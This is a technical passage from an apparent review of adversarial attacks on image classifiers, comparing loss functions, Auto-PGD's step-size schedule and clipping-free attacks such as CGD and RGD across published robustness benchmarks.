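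The untargeted DLR attack had five restarts and the targeted one had nine runs, one for each wrong class, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of the loss. But four extra runs are unlikely to explain a gap of 12 points. Targeted DLR gave the lower robust accuracy on all but one of the CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet networks in the comparison, though on MNIST it was usually the weaker attack.

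### When one logit dominates the gradient

A loss can send the attack in the wrong direction even when its gradient is large. The margin gradient is the sum of two parts, one that raises the rival's logit and one that lowers the true class's. If they point in opposite directions, the larger one decides the step. *Imbalanced Gradients* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2020) describes a case in which the true class's logit falls steeply towards one end of the interval, but not far enough to change the label. The rival's logit rises more gently towards the other end, where it would exceed the true class's, but the attack follows the steeper slope and moves away from that end.

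One experiment compared the full margin loss with its separate parts, using 20 steps of PGD with the same step size. On four defences with strongly imbalanced gradients, raising only the rival class's logit caused more misclassifications than using the full margin loss. On a network with standard adversarial training, it caused fewer.

Ma and colleagues suspected that label smoothing, a training technique that replaces the single correct label with a mixture that gives every class some weight, makes PGD overstate robustness. They trained the same architecture with and without it, then attacked both versions with ordinary PGD and with an attack that spends its first 20 steps on one part of the margin and its last 80 on the whole. With standard adversarial training, smoothing appeared to increase robust accuracy from 45.32% to 51.15% under PGD, but under the two-stage attack robust accuracy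 went from 44.70% to 44.54%. Smoothing also gave a network without adversarial training an apparent robust accuracy of 10.86% under PGD, when the true figure was zero. The two-stage attack also uses larger early steps than PGD did, so the experiment shows that PGD overstates the benefit of smoothing but doesn't prove that the imbalance is the only reason.

Trying every wrong class does not always overcome this. On the network trained with adversarial interpolation and label smoothing, running the plain margin loss against each class with short fixed steps left robust accuracy at 66.30%. Targeted DLR with Auto-PGD reduced it to 37.53%, and a version of the two-stage attack that tries each class reduced it to 37.54%. Both stronger attacks start with long steps, so some of the gap may come from step size rather than the loss.

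### Two rivals that take turns

A targeted attack must raise the score of its chosen class t above all the others, so it minimises the lead of the strongest other class, max zᵢ − z_t. Lowering that class's score can raise another's. Lin and colleagues show this for a CIFAR-10 image that Auto-PGD was trying to get classified as "horse". Over the last 40 of 100 steps, the top class alternated between "ship" and "truck", and "horse" never scored higher than both.

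Suppose, for example, that two pixels change by u and v brightness steps. Rival A leads the target by 0.9 + 0.3u − 0.5v, and rival B leads it by 0.85 − 0.5u + 0.3v. Each sign step changes both pixels by 1.

| Step | Margin loss: lead of A | Margin loss: lead of B | MD loss: lead of A | MD loss: lead of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| 1 | 0.10 | 1.65 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
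| 3 | 0.10 | 1.65 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| 5 | 0.10 | 1.65 | −0.10 | −0.15 |

With the margin loss, the attack lowers u and raises v to reduce A, then raises u and lowers v to reduce B. It keeps alternating between the same two images, even though no pixel is near its limit. Shorter steps don't help because u + v never changes.

The right-hand columns use the minimal difference (MD) loss, which Lin and colleagues designed to prevent this:

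MD = Σ max(0, zᵢ + δ − z_t).

The attack minimises this sum. Only the classes ahead of the target contribute to it, so the attack pushes all of them down together. The constant δ, set to 10⁻¹⁵, handles ties.

To see how common the alternation is, Lin and colleagues ran targeted Auto-PGD with the margin loss on 512 CIFAR-10 images at 320 limits up to 32/255. On one network, the prediction for 226 of the images changed to the same class at least ten times at one or more limits. On a second network, this happened for 265 images. These counts overstate how often it happens at any single limit, and the attack may still succeed on an image whose prediction alternates. The number of successful attacks is a better measure of the harm. At 16/255, Auto-PGD found between 0.6% and 4.5% more targeted adversarial examples with the MD loss than with the best of cross-entropy, margin and DLR, depending on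 the network.

The benefit applies mainly to targeted attacks. In the horse example, the network classifies the picture as a ship at some steps and a truck at others. At least one of those labels must be wrong, so an untargeted evaluation would already have counted the attack as successful. Lin and colleagues also use the MD loss in their attack that avoids clipping each step.

### Combining losses

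No single loss is best for every network. Croce and Hein ran untargeted Auto-PGD on 43 networks with l∞ defences and measured an average robust accuracy of 54.00% with cross-entropy, 49.46% with the margin loss and 48.53% with DLR. Switching from cross-entropy to DLR lowered the average by 5.5 points, while replacing the best fixed-step attack with Auto-PGD had lowered it by only 0.8 points. Much of the drop from switching losses came from a few defences whose robustness had been badly overstated. For networks with l2 defences, the three losses gave nearly the same results.

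Antoniou, Georgiou and Potamianos (2022), in *Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks*, compared the losses on 25 networks from RobustBench, using 100 steps of size ε/4 and starting from the clean input. The margin loss gave the lowest robust accuracy on 22 networks and cross-entropy on two, and they tied on the other. DLR was never the best. It did better in Croce and Hein's tests because it failed less badly on unusual defences. In those tests, the margin loss was up to 21 points worse than DLR on a single network and never more than 5 points better.

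Antoniou and colleagues changed the loss halfway through a run, using cross-entropy for the first 50 steps and DLR for the last 50. This beat all three single-loss attacks on all 25 networks without extra computation. Robust accuracy was lower than under the better of cross-entropy and DLR alone, by an average of 1.39 points on CIFAR-10, 1.19 on CIFAR-100 and 2.29 on ImageNet. Switching between margin and DLR gained almost nothing, probably because the two losses are so similar.

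Cross-entropy also remains useful against defences that add randomness to the network. Croce and Hein tested nine such defences, and cross-entropy beat untargeted DLR on all of them. A picture that only just crosses the decision boundary may cross back when the random component changes. Maximising cross-entropy keeps lowering the true class's probability after the first wrong answer, which makes the error more likely to last. AutoAttack's standard version therefore runs Auto-PGD twice, once with untargeted cross-entropy and once with targeted DLR against nine wrong classes.

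## Auto-PGD: letting the attack set its own step size

Even with a well-chosen loss, the user of ordinary PGD must choose a step size, and the best one differs between networks. Croce and Hein designed Auto-PGD to remove that choice. The user picks the loss, the limit ε and the number of steps, and fixed rules determine the rest.

### Three faults of fixed-step PGD

Croce and Hein named the fixed step size as the first fault in PGD. A fixed step does not guarantee convergence even on simple problems with a single peak, and the result can depend heavily on the step size chosen. With cross-entropy loss, 100 steps and five restarts, increasing the step size from ε/4 to 2ε lowered the robust accuracy of Mustafa and colleagues' CIFAR-10 defence from 13.79% to 4.39%, but raised that of Chan and colleagues' CIFAR-10 defence from 1.89% to 9.67%. Using either step size for both networks would therefore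 have overstated the robustness of one of them.

*Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (2026) tested classifiers for cybersecurity data and found that PGD with ten steps of 0.01 was weaker than the single-step FGSM, but stronger with steps of 0.05 or more. The short step is enough to explain this result if the attack starts at the original input and the perturbation limit is above 0.10. Ten steps of 0.01 can move a value by at most 0.10, so the attack never reaches the edge of the ball and clipping to the ball changes nothing. The paper instead attributes the weakness to the projection after each step.

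The second fault is that PGD does not adapt to its budget, the number of steps it is given. From the same starting point, the first 100 steps of a 1,000-step run are the same as those of a 100-step run. Most of the extra steps add little, because the loss levels off early. Croce and Hein found that only extremely small steps avoid this plateau, and that such steps do not lead to a better final result.

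PGD's third fault is that it keeps the same step size whether the loss is rising steadily or the attack is jumping back and forth across a peak.

### The algorithm

Auto-PGD starts with very long steps, which explore the whole allowed set, and shortens them when progress stalls. Each step first makes an ordinary PGD move of size η to a provisional point z, then mixes that move with the previous one:

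z = P(xₜ + η · sign(g))

xₜ₊₁ = P(xₜ + 0.75 · (z − xₜ) + 0.25 · (xₜ − xₜ₋₁)).

Here P is the projection onto the allowed set and g is the gradient at xₜ. The first step has no previous move to mix in, so it goes straight to z. Under an l2 limit, the step uses the gradient rescaled to length 1 instead of the gradient's sign.

The step size η starts at 2ε, the full width of the l∞ ball. At each of a series of checkpoints, the attack halves η if either of these conditions holds:

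1. The loss rose on fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint.
2. The attack did not halve η at the last checkpoint, and the highest loss found so far has not improved since then.

The first condition detects steps that keep overshooting. The second detects a run whose loss rises on most steps but never passes its earlier maximum, as in a cycle with several small rises and one large drop. After halving η, the attack returns to the image with the highest loss so far, because shorter steps keep the search close to its starting point.

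The first checkpoint comes after 22% of the steps. Each later interval is three percentage points shorter than the one before it, down to a minimum of 6%. In a run of 100 steps, the checkpoints fall at steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. The table shows the attack's smallest possible step sizes, which it reaches if it halves η at every checkpoint.

| Steps | Step size after halving at every checkpoint | Brightness levels at ε = 8/255 | Rises in the loss needed to avoid halving under condition 1 |
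|---|---|---|---|
| 1–22 | 2ε | 16 | 17 of 22 |
| 23–41 | ε | 8 | 15 of 19 |
| 42–57 | ε/2 | 4 | 12 of 16 |
| 58–70 | ε/4 | 2 | 10 of 13 |
| 71–80 | ε/8 | 1 | 8 of 10 |
| 81–87 | ε/16 | 0.5 | 6 of 7 |
| 88–93 | ε/32 | 0.25 | 5 of 6 |
| 94–99 | ε/64 | 0.125 | 5 of 6 |
| 100 | ε/128 | 0.0625 | no checkpoint follows |

A 100-step run therefore cannot use the popular step size of ε/4 before step 58. The checkpoints are set as fractions of the planned number of steps, so the user has to fix that number in advance. A 1,000-step run keeps its step size at 2ε for the first 220 steps, and stopping it at step 100 gives a much worse search than a run planned for 100 steps.

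Torchattacks' version of Auto-PGD follows these rules closely, except that it also halves η when the loss has risen on exactly 75% of the steps. In a 100-step run, this matters only at step 57. A more serious problem is that the attack takes only 10 steps by default, and each progress check after step 2 covers only one step.

### One run through two checkpoints

In an earlier example, a pixel value could change by at most 8 brightness levels, and the loss was highest at a change of 7. Fixed steps of 2 left the change alternating between 6 and 8. Torchattacks' implementation of Auto-PGD handles the same value as follows.

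The first step of 16 takes the change from 0 to 16, and clipping cuts it to 8. This is past the peak, so the gradient now points inwards and the provisional point is −8. The mixing rule gives 8 + 0.75 · (−16) + 0.25 · 8 = −2. The next two steps take the change to 3 and back to 8. It then cycles through nearly the same three values, about −2.7, 2.7 and 8. The loss falls on one of these moves and rises on the other two, so by step 22 it has risen 15 times. The first condition requires 17 rises to keep the step size, so the attack halves η to 8. The change is already at 8, its best value so far.

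During the next 19 steps, the value cycles through roughly 2.7, 5.3 and 8. The loss rises only 12 times, fewer than the required 15, so at step 41 the attack halves η again, to 4, and moves the value from about 2.7 back to 8. Step 42 takes it to 5 and step 43 to 6.5, which is closer to the peak than the fixed-step attack ever came. Later halvings bring it even closer.

### Momentum that survives clipping

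Like the heavy-ball term described earlier, the momentum term xₜ − xₜ₋₁ is the difference between two images that the attack has already projected, so a pixel value that stays at its limit builds up no outward momentum. The first inward gradient moves it inwards by three quarters of η, if it has that much room. While η stays constant, an inward gradient also immediately reverses a value that reached its limit on the last step. That step moved the value by at most η, so the momentum pushes it outwards by at most a quarter of η while the new gradient pulls it inwards by three quarters.

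Auto-PGD therefore avoids the stale momentum that clipping can cause, although it clips twice in every step. The other effects remain. Values at their limits still don't move when their gradients point outward, and the sign function still discards the size of each gradient. Under l2, Torchattacks projects onto the ball and then clips to the box both times, so the attack can lose part of its allowance twice in one step.

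When the attack returns to the best image, the next momentum term includes the jump back from the abandoned search, in both the published algorithm and the Torchattacks code. If the return moves a value from −8 to 0, the momentum term pushes it another 2 levels in the same direction, whatever the new step size. The push shrinks by a factor of four with each further step, so it matters most when η is already small.

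### How much it gains over fixed-step PGD

Croce and Hein first compared the attacks on four adversarially trained networks for MNIST and CIFAR-10. They ran fixed-step PGD with momentum for 1,000 steps at seven step sizes from ε/100 to 2ε, and Auto-PGD with budgets from 25 to 1,000 steps. Auto-PGD reached the highest average loss at every budget, and almost always the lowest robust accuracy. With a larger budget, its loss rose more slowly at first but ended higher.

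Liang and colleagues argue that AutoAttack's default of 100 steps is often too few for Auto-PGD. They ran it for 500 steps on 88 CIFAR-10 images and 1,000 steps on 85 ImageNet images, and recorded the step at which it found the highest loss. That step varied by image and often came after step 100. But a 500-step run is still using a step size of 2ε at step 100, because its first checkpoint comes at step 110. Its highest loss would therefore come late even if a 100-step run could have reached the same loss. Croce and Hein's plots are better evidence for larger budgets because they compare complete runs.

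The larger comparison, mentioned earlier, is between Auto-PGD and six fixed-step versions of PGD on 43 networks with l∞ defences. Every attack had 100 steps and five restarts.

| Loss | Average robust accuracy, PGD with momentum and steps of ε/4 | Average robust accuracy, Auto-PGD | Networks on which Auto-PGD beat all six versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 54.84% | 54.00% | 32 of 43 |
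| Margin | 50.42% | 49.46% | 37 of 43 |
| DLR | 50.47% | 48.53% | 35 of 43 |

The last column is the more impressive result, since running all six versions takes six times as much computation. The averages overstate the usual gain. With cross-entropy, the median difference between the two attacks in the table was only 0.25 points, and Mustafa and colleagues' network accounts for about a quarter of the difference in the average. Its robust accuracy was 13.33% under PGD and 4.48% under Auto-PGD. On each of six networks with l2 defences, Auto-PGD with cross-entropy came within 0.05 points of the best fixed-step version. Auto-PGD mainly protects against a bad choice of step size, which is a real risk under l∞ but hardly matters under l2.

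Auto-PGD was the weaker attack mainly on networks where steps of 2ε worked best, probably because of gradient masking. Croce and Hein compare taking such long steps to a random search partly guided by the gradient. The table shows the robust accuracy of five such CIFAR-10 networks under cross-entropy. Two come from Wang and Zhang, and the others from Zhang and Wang, Kim and Wang, and Zhang and Xu, who proposed adversarial interpolation training.

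| Network | PGD, ε/4 | PGD, 2ε | PGD, 2ε, with momentum | Auto-PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and Wang | 66.79% | 57.31% | 61.15% | 62.03% |
| Zhang and Xu | 71.42% | 62.52% | 68.88% | 69.36% |
| Kim and Wang | 58.24% | 51.29% | 54.17% | 54.80% |
| Wang and Zhang, first | 60.61% | 54.96% | 56.89% | 57.19% |
| Wang and Zhang, second | 69.10% | 61.03% | 67.71% | 67.77% |

Adding momentum to the 2ε attack brings its result within 0.9 points of Auto-PGD's on all five networks, so most of Auto-PGD's disadvantage here seems to come from its momentum rather than from shortening its steps. Without momentum, steps of 2ε jump from corner to corner of the allowed set. As in the worked example, momentum leaves many pixel values between their limits, which may make the random search less effective.

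The loss mattered far more than the step size on these networks. Auto-PGD with the targeted DLR loss reduced their robust accuracy to between 29.73% and 37.54%, well below every figure in the table.

### A conflict with later measurements

Doldo and colleagues concluded the opposite in 2025, writing that plain PGD is often the more powerful attack. They ran Auto-PGD with cross-entropy loss on seven RobustBench networks and compared it with plain PGD using fixed steps of ε/4 from the clean input, with at most 500 steps and no restarts.

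| Dataset | Network | Auto-PGD | Fixed-step PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | Improving_edm | 56.48% | 45.02% |
| CIFAR-100 | Improving_trades | 51.01% | 40.30% |
| CIFAR-100 | WRN-70-16 | 48.41% | 48.19% |
| CIFAR-100 | XCiT-L12 | 38.46% | 38.93% |
| CIFAR-10 | Carmon2019 | 69.35% | 62.02% |
| CIFAR-10 | XCiT-L12 | 70.09% | 59.05% |
| CIFAR-10 | R18_ddpm | 58.38% | 59.61% |

Croce and Hein also tested Carmon2019, the network from *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*. In their 2020 results, a single 100-step run of Auto-PGD with cross-entropy left it with 61.74% robust accuracy. Doldo and colleagues report a higher figure, 69.35%, for an attack that used more computation, although more restarts can hardly make an attack weaker.

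The 2025 paper reports 3,467,500 Auto-PGD steps on the 6,935 images that survived, or exactly 500 per image. This matches the original comparison, which it describes as five runs of 100 steps. Croce and Hein's result with five such runs was 61.47%, almost eight points below the 2025 figure. For fixed steps of ε/4, the two papers nearly agree, with 61.86% in 2020 and 62.02% in 2025, and they give the same clean accuracy, 89.69%. A different network, test set or limit is therefore an unlikely cause of the Auto-PGD gap, since it should have changed the fixed-step result as well.

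The cause of this discrepancy is unknown, and Doldo and colleagues do not discuss it. They present their findings as a rerun on new architectures without tuning, but Carmon2019 was not new. They say they used AutoAttack's own implementation, and the Ecosyste.ms record lists no later correction to that code that would explain the discrepancy. The Torchattacks version contains nothing that would account for a gap of this size at 100 steps. Cycling does not distinguish the affected networks from the others either. On three of the four networks with large gaps, fixed-step PGD began cycling late or hardly ever, but on the CIFAR-10 version of XCiT-L12 it typically did so within 40 steps.

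A later measurement supports one of the other rows. *Breaking the Trade-off between Performance and Cost with an Improved Untargeted APGD* (Al-Najjar and Jelasity, 2026) reports an attack on a CIFAR-100 network with the same architecture and clean accuracy as WRN-70-16. One run of Auto-PGD with cross-entropy left a robust accuracy of 48.12%, close to the 48.41% that Doldo and colleagues found. On the three networks without a large gap, Auto-PGD was stronger by 0.47 and 1.23 points and weaker by 0.22, which fits the modest advantage seen in 2020. The four large gaps are weak evidence against Auto-PGD until someone reproduces them, particularly as one contradicts an earlier measurement. An evaluator who finds robust accuracy several points higher under Auto-PGD than under plain PGD on an ordinary adversarially trained network should check the run before reporting it.

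Doldo and colleagues also object that the 2020 comparison was unfair because fixed-step PGD wasted steps in loops when it could have restarted. In their tests, restarting after each loop lowered robust accuracy by at most 0.34 points, which is about as large as Auto-PGD's median advantage, so the objection is partly justified for typical networks. On Carmon2019, however, PGD with these restarts still left robust accuracy at 61.92%, compared with 61.47% under Auto-PGD in 2020.

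They report only cross-entropy results for Auto-PGD because DLR made a marginal difference in their tests. The difference was larger in Al-Najjar and Jelasity's results for the CIFAR-100 network above, where switching to DLR lowered robust accuracy from 48.12% to 43.92%. That drop is far larger than replacing fixed steps could plausibly produce.

### Benchmarks and newer variants

*AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) compared 102 implementations of 20 attacks, with the same limit on forward and backward passes through the network. Some implementations of the same attack performed significantly differently, and the study found five programming errors.

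AttackBench scores an attack across all values of the limit ε. For each image, it takes the smallest successful change that any of the attacks found, then plots the robust accuracy this ideal combination would give at each ε. An attack scores 1 if its own curve matches that one and less if it needs larger changes. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025), which summarises the results for nine networks, lists Auto-PGD, σ-zero, DDN and PDPGD as the attacks that consistently did best on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Auto-PGD took more computation than PDPGD, especially on ImageNet.

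Part of Auto-PGD's advantage may come from varying the step size, whether or not the changes respond to the loss. *WITCHcraft* (2020) drew PGD's step sizes at random. On MNIST, random step sizes gave a lower robust accuracy than a fixed step, averaged over six trials, and the gap widened as the number of steps grew from 100 to 500.

Recent variants have mostly changed Auto-PGD's loss and kept its step-size rules. Al-Najjar and Jelasity looked for an untargeted attack as strong as running targeted DLR against nine wrong classes. Their Variant A uses cross-entropy for the one gradient Auto-PGD computes at its starting point, before the main loop, and DLR for all the others. Variant B does the reverse. Variant A+ adds a few opening steps that push the image away from the class the network ranks tenth. The table gives their results for the CIFAR-100 network.

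| Version of Auto-PGD | Robust accuracy | Time in seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 48.12% | 1,106 |
| Variant B | 47.19% | 1,107 |
| DLR | 43.92% | 1,103 |
| Variant A | 43.14% | 1,103 |
| Variant A+ | 42.88% | 1,107 |
| Targeted DLR | 42.70% | 6,343 |

Variant A was stronger than plain DLR on all 12 networks tested. Variant A+ came within 0.2 points of the targeted attack on 11 of them and within 0.7 points on the other. A single gradient can matter this much because the first step, of size 2ε, moves nearly every pixel value to one of its limits.

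There may be another reason for the gain. In the Torchattacks code, the calculation at the starting point also records the first "best" loss. If Variant A stores a cross-entropy loss there, it is positive, while the DLR loss of a correctly classified image is never above zero. No correctly classified iterate could then replace the starting point as the best image, so every halving of the step size would return the attack to the starting point. Al-Najjar and Jelasity do not say how they handled this, so their experiment does not show that the first gradient alone caused the improvement.

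Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026) write in *SDM* that gradient-based attacks have advanced little since Auto-PGD. Their attack returns to a fixed step size with sign updates and clipping, but changes the loss in stages. The first stage lowers the probability of the true class. Later stages widen the gap between the strongest wrong class and the true class, partly by pushing down lower-ranked classes. They report that the attack is stronger than earlier methods and uses less computation, which suggests that a good sequence of losses can make up for a fixed step size.

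One of their examples also shows a weakness in Auto-PGD's return to the image with the highest loss. In this real case of the mismatch between loss and label described earlier, a failed attack had a cross-entropy loss of 1.196, while a successful attack on the same image had a loss of only 1.057. Given both results, Auto-PGD with cross-entropy would continue from the failed one. The Torchattacks code would still count the success, because it checks the label at every step. But if the attack has not yet succeeded on an image, the same rule can return the search to a point further from the decision boundary than one it has already visited.

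The largest reported improvement over the standard tests comes from *Efficient Robustness Evaluation via Constraint Relaxation* (2025). Its attack had a higher success rate than the full AutoAttack in 95 of 105 comparisons on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, with 38.3 times fewer forward passes and 15.9 times fewer backward passes.

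## Attacks that handle the limit without clipping each step

Clipping after every step may waste part of the search, so researchers have tried to find more adversarial examples by enforcing the limit in other ways, including penalties, substitute variables, delayed clipping, moving limits and general-purpose solvers. In direct comparisons, most of these attacks lower robust accuracy by less than one percentage point more than a good clipping attack does, and some are weaker.

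### Three ways to keep pixels between 0 and 1

Carlini and Wagner ran an early comparison, limited to the box constraint. Their attack looks for the smallest change that produces a chosen label t, by minimising

‖x′ − x‖ + c · f(x′), with f(x′) = max(0, max zᵢ − z_t),

where the inner maximum runs over all classes except t. The function f falls to zero once the target class has the highest logit, and the constant c sets how much that matters relative to the size of the change. There is no ε, so only the box needs separate treatment.

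The first method clips the picture to the box after each step, as PGD does. Carlini and Wagner warned that this can work poorly with momentum, because clipping changes the picture but not the optimiser's stored averages.

The second treatment lets pixel values leave the box and puts the clipping inside the objective, so the network receives only a clipped copy. Suppose a step takes a pixel value from 0.98 to 1.05. The network receives 1.00, as it would if the value were 1.04 or 1.06, so f is flat there and its derivative with respect to that value is zero. The gradient therefore doesn't indicate whether the attack would later do better with the pixel at 0.90.

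The third treatment replaces each pixel value v with a new variable w:

v = ½ · (tanh(w) + 1).

Since tanh always lies between −1 and 1, the pixel value v stays between 0 and 1, and the attack can search over w without constraints. The flat region becomes a gentle slope. The derivative of v with respect to w is 2v(1 − v), which is 0.5 for a mid-grey pixel and 0.039 for a pixel at 0.98, about 13 times smaller. This derivative scales a plain gradient step twice, first in the gradient with respect to w and again when the change in w is converted to a change in v, so the bright pixel moves about 160 times more slowly than the grey one. Adam removes one of the two factors of 13 because it divides by recent gradient sizes.

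Carlini and Wagner tested all three on 1,000 MNIST examples with Adam. The table gives the mean l2 size of the change for the easiest wrong class, a random one and the hardest one. Every attack in the table succeeded on every image.

| Treatment of the box | Easiest target | Random target | Hardest target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clip after each step | 1.95 | 3.41 | 5.89 |
| Clip inside the objective | 2.18 | 4.11 | 7.50 |
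| tanh substitution | 1.94 | 3.47 | 6.03 |

Clipping each step tied with the tanh substitution on the easiest targets here and did slightly better on the others. The flat region made changes 12% to 27% larger. With cross-entropy in place of f, clipping each step beat tanh by about 5%. Carlini and Wagner still chose tanh for their l2 attack, which became the best-known version.

However, the attack tried 20 values of c for each image and took 10,000 Adam steps for each value. A method that only slowed the search would have had ample time to catch up, so the result provides little evidence about attacks of 20 or 100 steps. The test also didn't directly examine clipping to an ε-ball.

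The tanh substitution extends easily to an l∞ limit, because each pixel value still has its own allowed interval. But it suits that limit badly, since strong l∞ attacks push most values to the ends of their intervals, which tanh reaches only as its input w goes to infinity.

### Putting the limit into the loss

For l∞, Carlini and Wagner first penalised ‖x′ − x‖∞ directly. Only the largest change contributes to that norm, so the attack reduced one pixel's change while another grew, and then the two swapped roles. They then penalised every change above a threshold τ instead. The threshold starts at 1, and the attack multiplies it by 0.9 each time all the changes fit below it.

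On CIFAR-10 with random targets, this penalty attack needed a mean l∞ change of 0.013, compared with 0.014 for the basic iterative method, which clips each step. For the easiest targets, the basic iterative method did better, needing 0.008 compared with 0.009. The penalty attack took about ten times as long.

Lin and colleagues built a faster attack on a similar idea, constrained gradient descent (CGD). It keeps ε fixed and treats any excess as part of the loss. The overrun of a pixel value is its distance outside the permitted interval, or zero if it lies inside. The attack minimises

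w · MD + (1 − w) · Σ overrun²,

where MD is the minimal difference loss, which pushes down every class that scores above the target. The weight w starts at 0.1. (It has nothing to do with the tanh variable.) A run of 100 steps goes as follows:

1. Add a random number between −1 and 1 to each pixel value and clip to the allowed set. With ε = 8/255, this puts about 97% of the values at one end of their interval.
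2. Every 15 steps, halve a threshold that starts at 1.5ε for most networks.
3. Compute the MD loss and the overruns for the current picture, which may lie outside the allowed set.
4. If any single overrun exceeds the threshold, halve w.
5. On the first step, move every value by ε according to the sign of the gradient, and clip. On all later steps, make an Adam step and do not clip.
6. Round a copy of the picture to whole brightness levels, clip the copy to the allowed set, and stop if the network gives it the target label. Otherwise continue from the unrounded, unclipped picture.

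CGD therefore still clips in its starting point, its first step and every success test. What it avoids is carrying the clipped picture forward.

The falling weight is necessary because a squared penalty never quite brings a pixel value back to its limit. Suppose the MD loss falls by s for each unit that a value moves outwards. The two forces balance when w · s = 2(1 − w) · overrun, which gives

overrun = w · s / (2(1 − w)).

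If moving all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 lowers a network's MD loss by 1, the average s is about 0.01. At w = 0.1, a value with that s overruns its interval by only 0.15 brightness levels, but a very sensitive value with s = 1 would settle 14 levels outside. This fits Lin and colleagues' observation that searches got stuck with most values inside the limit and a few far beyond it. Halving w four times brings the sensitive value to within one level of its interval.

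Lowering w should not much slow the pixels whose values are inside their intervals. These pixels have no overrun, so their whole gradient comes from the MD loss, and Adam divides by recent gradient sizes, which cancels most of the effect of a smaller weight.

Using Adam here also avoids most of the stale momentum that clipping causes. After the first step, the picture changes by exactly the update Adam computes, and Adam's stored averages include the penalty's gradient, which pushes the picture back towards the allowed set. However, the network often receives pictures outside that set, sometimes with pixel values below 0 or above 1, and the gradient there may poorly reflect how the loss changes inside the set.

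### What CGD gained

Lin and colleagues compared CGD with Auto-PGD on seven adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks and two ImageNet networks. All attacks were targeted and took 100 steps. For CIFAR-10 they used one target per image, 20 random starts and limits of 8/255 and 16/255. For ImageNet they used five targets and five starts.

With the same MD loss, CGD found on average 0.3% to 1.3% more adversarial examples than Auto-PGD. At a limit of 16/255, it found more in 139 of 140 sets of 10,000 attempts. The advantage was statistically significant in 11 of 16 combinations of network and limit (paired Wilcoxon signed-rank test, corrected for multiple tests). CGD also ran 11% to 19% faster than the Auto-PGD attacks.

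These percentages are relative to the number of successes, so the effect on robust accuracy is smaller. Lin and colleagues also counted the images that each attack broke and the other did not, and the difference between the two counts is the net gain. At 16/255, CGD broke between 16 and 63 more images per 10,000 than Auto-PGD with the MD loss, depending on the network. At the usual limit of 8/255, the net gain ranged from 1 to 59 images, with a median of 5, or 0.05 percentage points.

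The larger figures in the paper compare CGD with Auto-PGD using older losses, and most of that gain came from the change of loss. On ImageNet at 8/255, CGD found 13.6% more adversarial examples than Auto-PGD with the margin loss. This is a net gain of only 43 images in 50,000 attempts, because targeted attacks rarely succeed on this network. Switching Auto-PGD to the MD loss accounts for 38 of the 43. Over the seven CIFAR-10 networks at 16/255, the change of loss accounts for about 60% of CGD's gain over the best older version of Auto-PGD.

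The remaining difference does not isolate the harm from clipping, because CGD also replaced the sign step with Adam, which uses the size of the gradient as well as its sign. Lin and colleagues also chose CGD's starting threshold separately for each network, and the best value was 5ε for one CIFAR-10 network and 8ε for ImageNet. They argue correctly that a white-box attacker is free to tune, but Auto-PGD was not tuned this way. A cleaner experiment would keep Adam and the MD loss and replace only the penalty with clipping.

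Lin and colleagues also built an untargeted version of CGD, whose loss is the true class's lead over the strongest rival, cut off at zero. It outperformed Auto-PGD with the same loss in 28 of 35 comparisons at 4/255, 31 at 8/255 and all 35 at 16/255, finding 0.3% to 2% more adversarial examples on average. The advantage was more consistent at larger limits, where pixel values have more room to move, which doesn't fit the idea that CGD helps mainly by reducing the effect of a tight limit.

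### Carrying an unclipped total

The attack by Yang and colleagues that keeps an unclipped running total, described earlier, is called raw gradient descent (RGD). If u is the total and x the original image, each step is

uₜ₊₁ = uₜ + α · g, with g computed at x + clip(uₜ).

Like Carlini and Wagner's second treatment, RGD gives the network a clipped copy, but it uses a different derivative. Carlini and Wagner differentiate through the clipping, which gives zero for any value past its limit. RGD takes the gradient at the clipped picture and applies it to the total as if there had been no clipping. Suppose a pixel's total is 12 brightness levels, the limit is 8, and the gradient now points inwards with steps of 1. Under RGD, the total falls back to 8 after four steps and the pixel starts to move on the fifth. With a zero gradient, the total would stay at 12.

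| Attack | Picture the network receives | What happens to a value past its limit |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | clipped | returns to the limit before the next step |
| Clipping inside the objective | clipped copy | has a zero gradient and can get stuck |
| RGD | clipped copy | keeps following the gradient at the limit |
| CGD | unclipped | the penalty pulls it back |

Yang and colleagues also tested whether RGD's small early lead over sign-based attacks lasts. They replaced the first two steps of a 100-step Auto-PGD run with RGD steps on 11 networks for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. After those two steps, robust accuracy was 0.60 to 3.03 points lower than with Auto-PGD alone. After all 100 steps, the difference shrank to 0 to 0.33 points, with a median of 0.11.

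Another measurement weakens their explanation that larger movements make a stronger attack. On the seventh step, RGD was still the stronger attack, although it moved each pixel value by 0.0017 on average, about half of PGD's 0.0032.

The gains look far larger in adversarial training, where attacks have to be short. Yang and colleagues trained three CIFAR-10 architectures with each attack and tested them with ten steps of PGD. Training with RGD instead of PGD raised robust accuracy by 14 to 17 points when the training attack took five steps, and by 1.7 to 9 points when it took ten. But the networks trained with PGD were unusually weak. One kept only 26.0% accuracy, while Mądry and colleagues' network had kept 50.0% against a seven-step attack years earlier. Poor tuning of the PGD training may explain part of the gap, and ten steps of PGD is too weak a test to rule out gradient masking in the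 networks trained with RGD.

### Steps that never leave the allowed set

The Frank–Wolfe method, an optimisation algorithm from 1956, needs no projection at all. At each step it finds the point s of the allowed set where the linear prediction g · s is highest, then moves part of the way there:

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + γ · (s − xₜ), with γ between 0 and 1.

The allowed set is convex, so every point on the line segment from xₜ to s is valid. Under l∞, each pixel value in s is at whichever end of its allowed interval the gradient points to. A step from the original image with γ = 1 is then FGSM with the box constraint included. Under l1, s comes from the rule Croce and Hein proved for the steepest step. The rule moves pixel values as far as the limits allow, in order of gradient size, largest first. Under l2, the attack adds a multiple of the gradient to the original image, clips the result to the box,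 and raises the multiple until the change has length ε.

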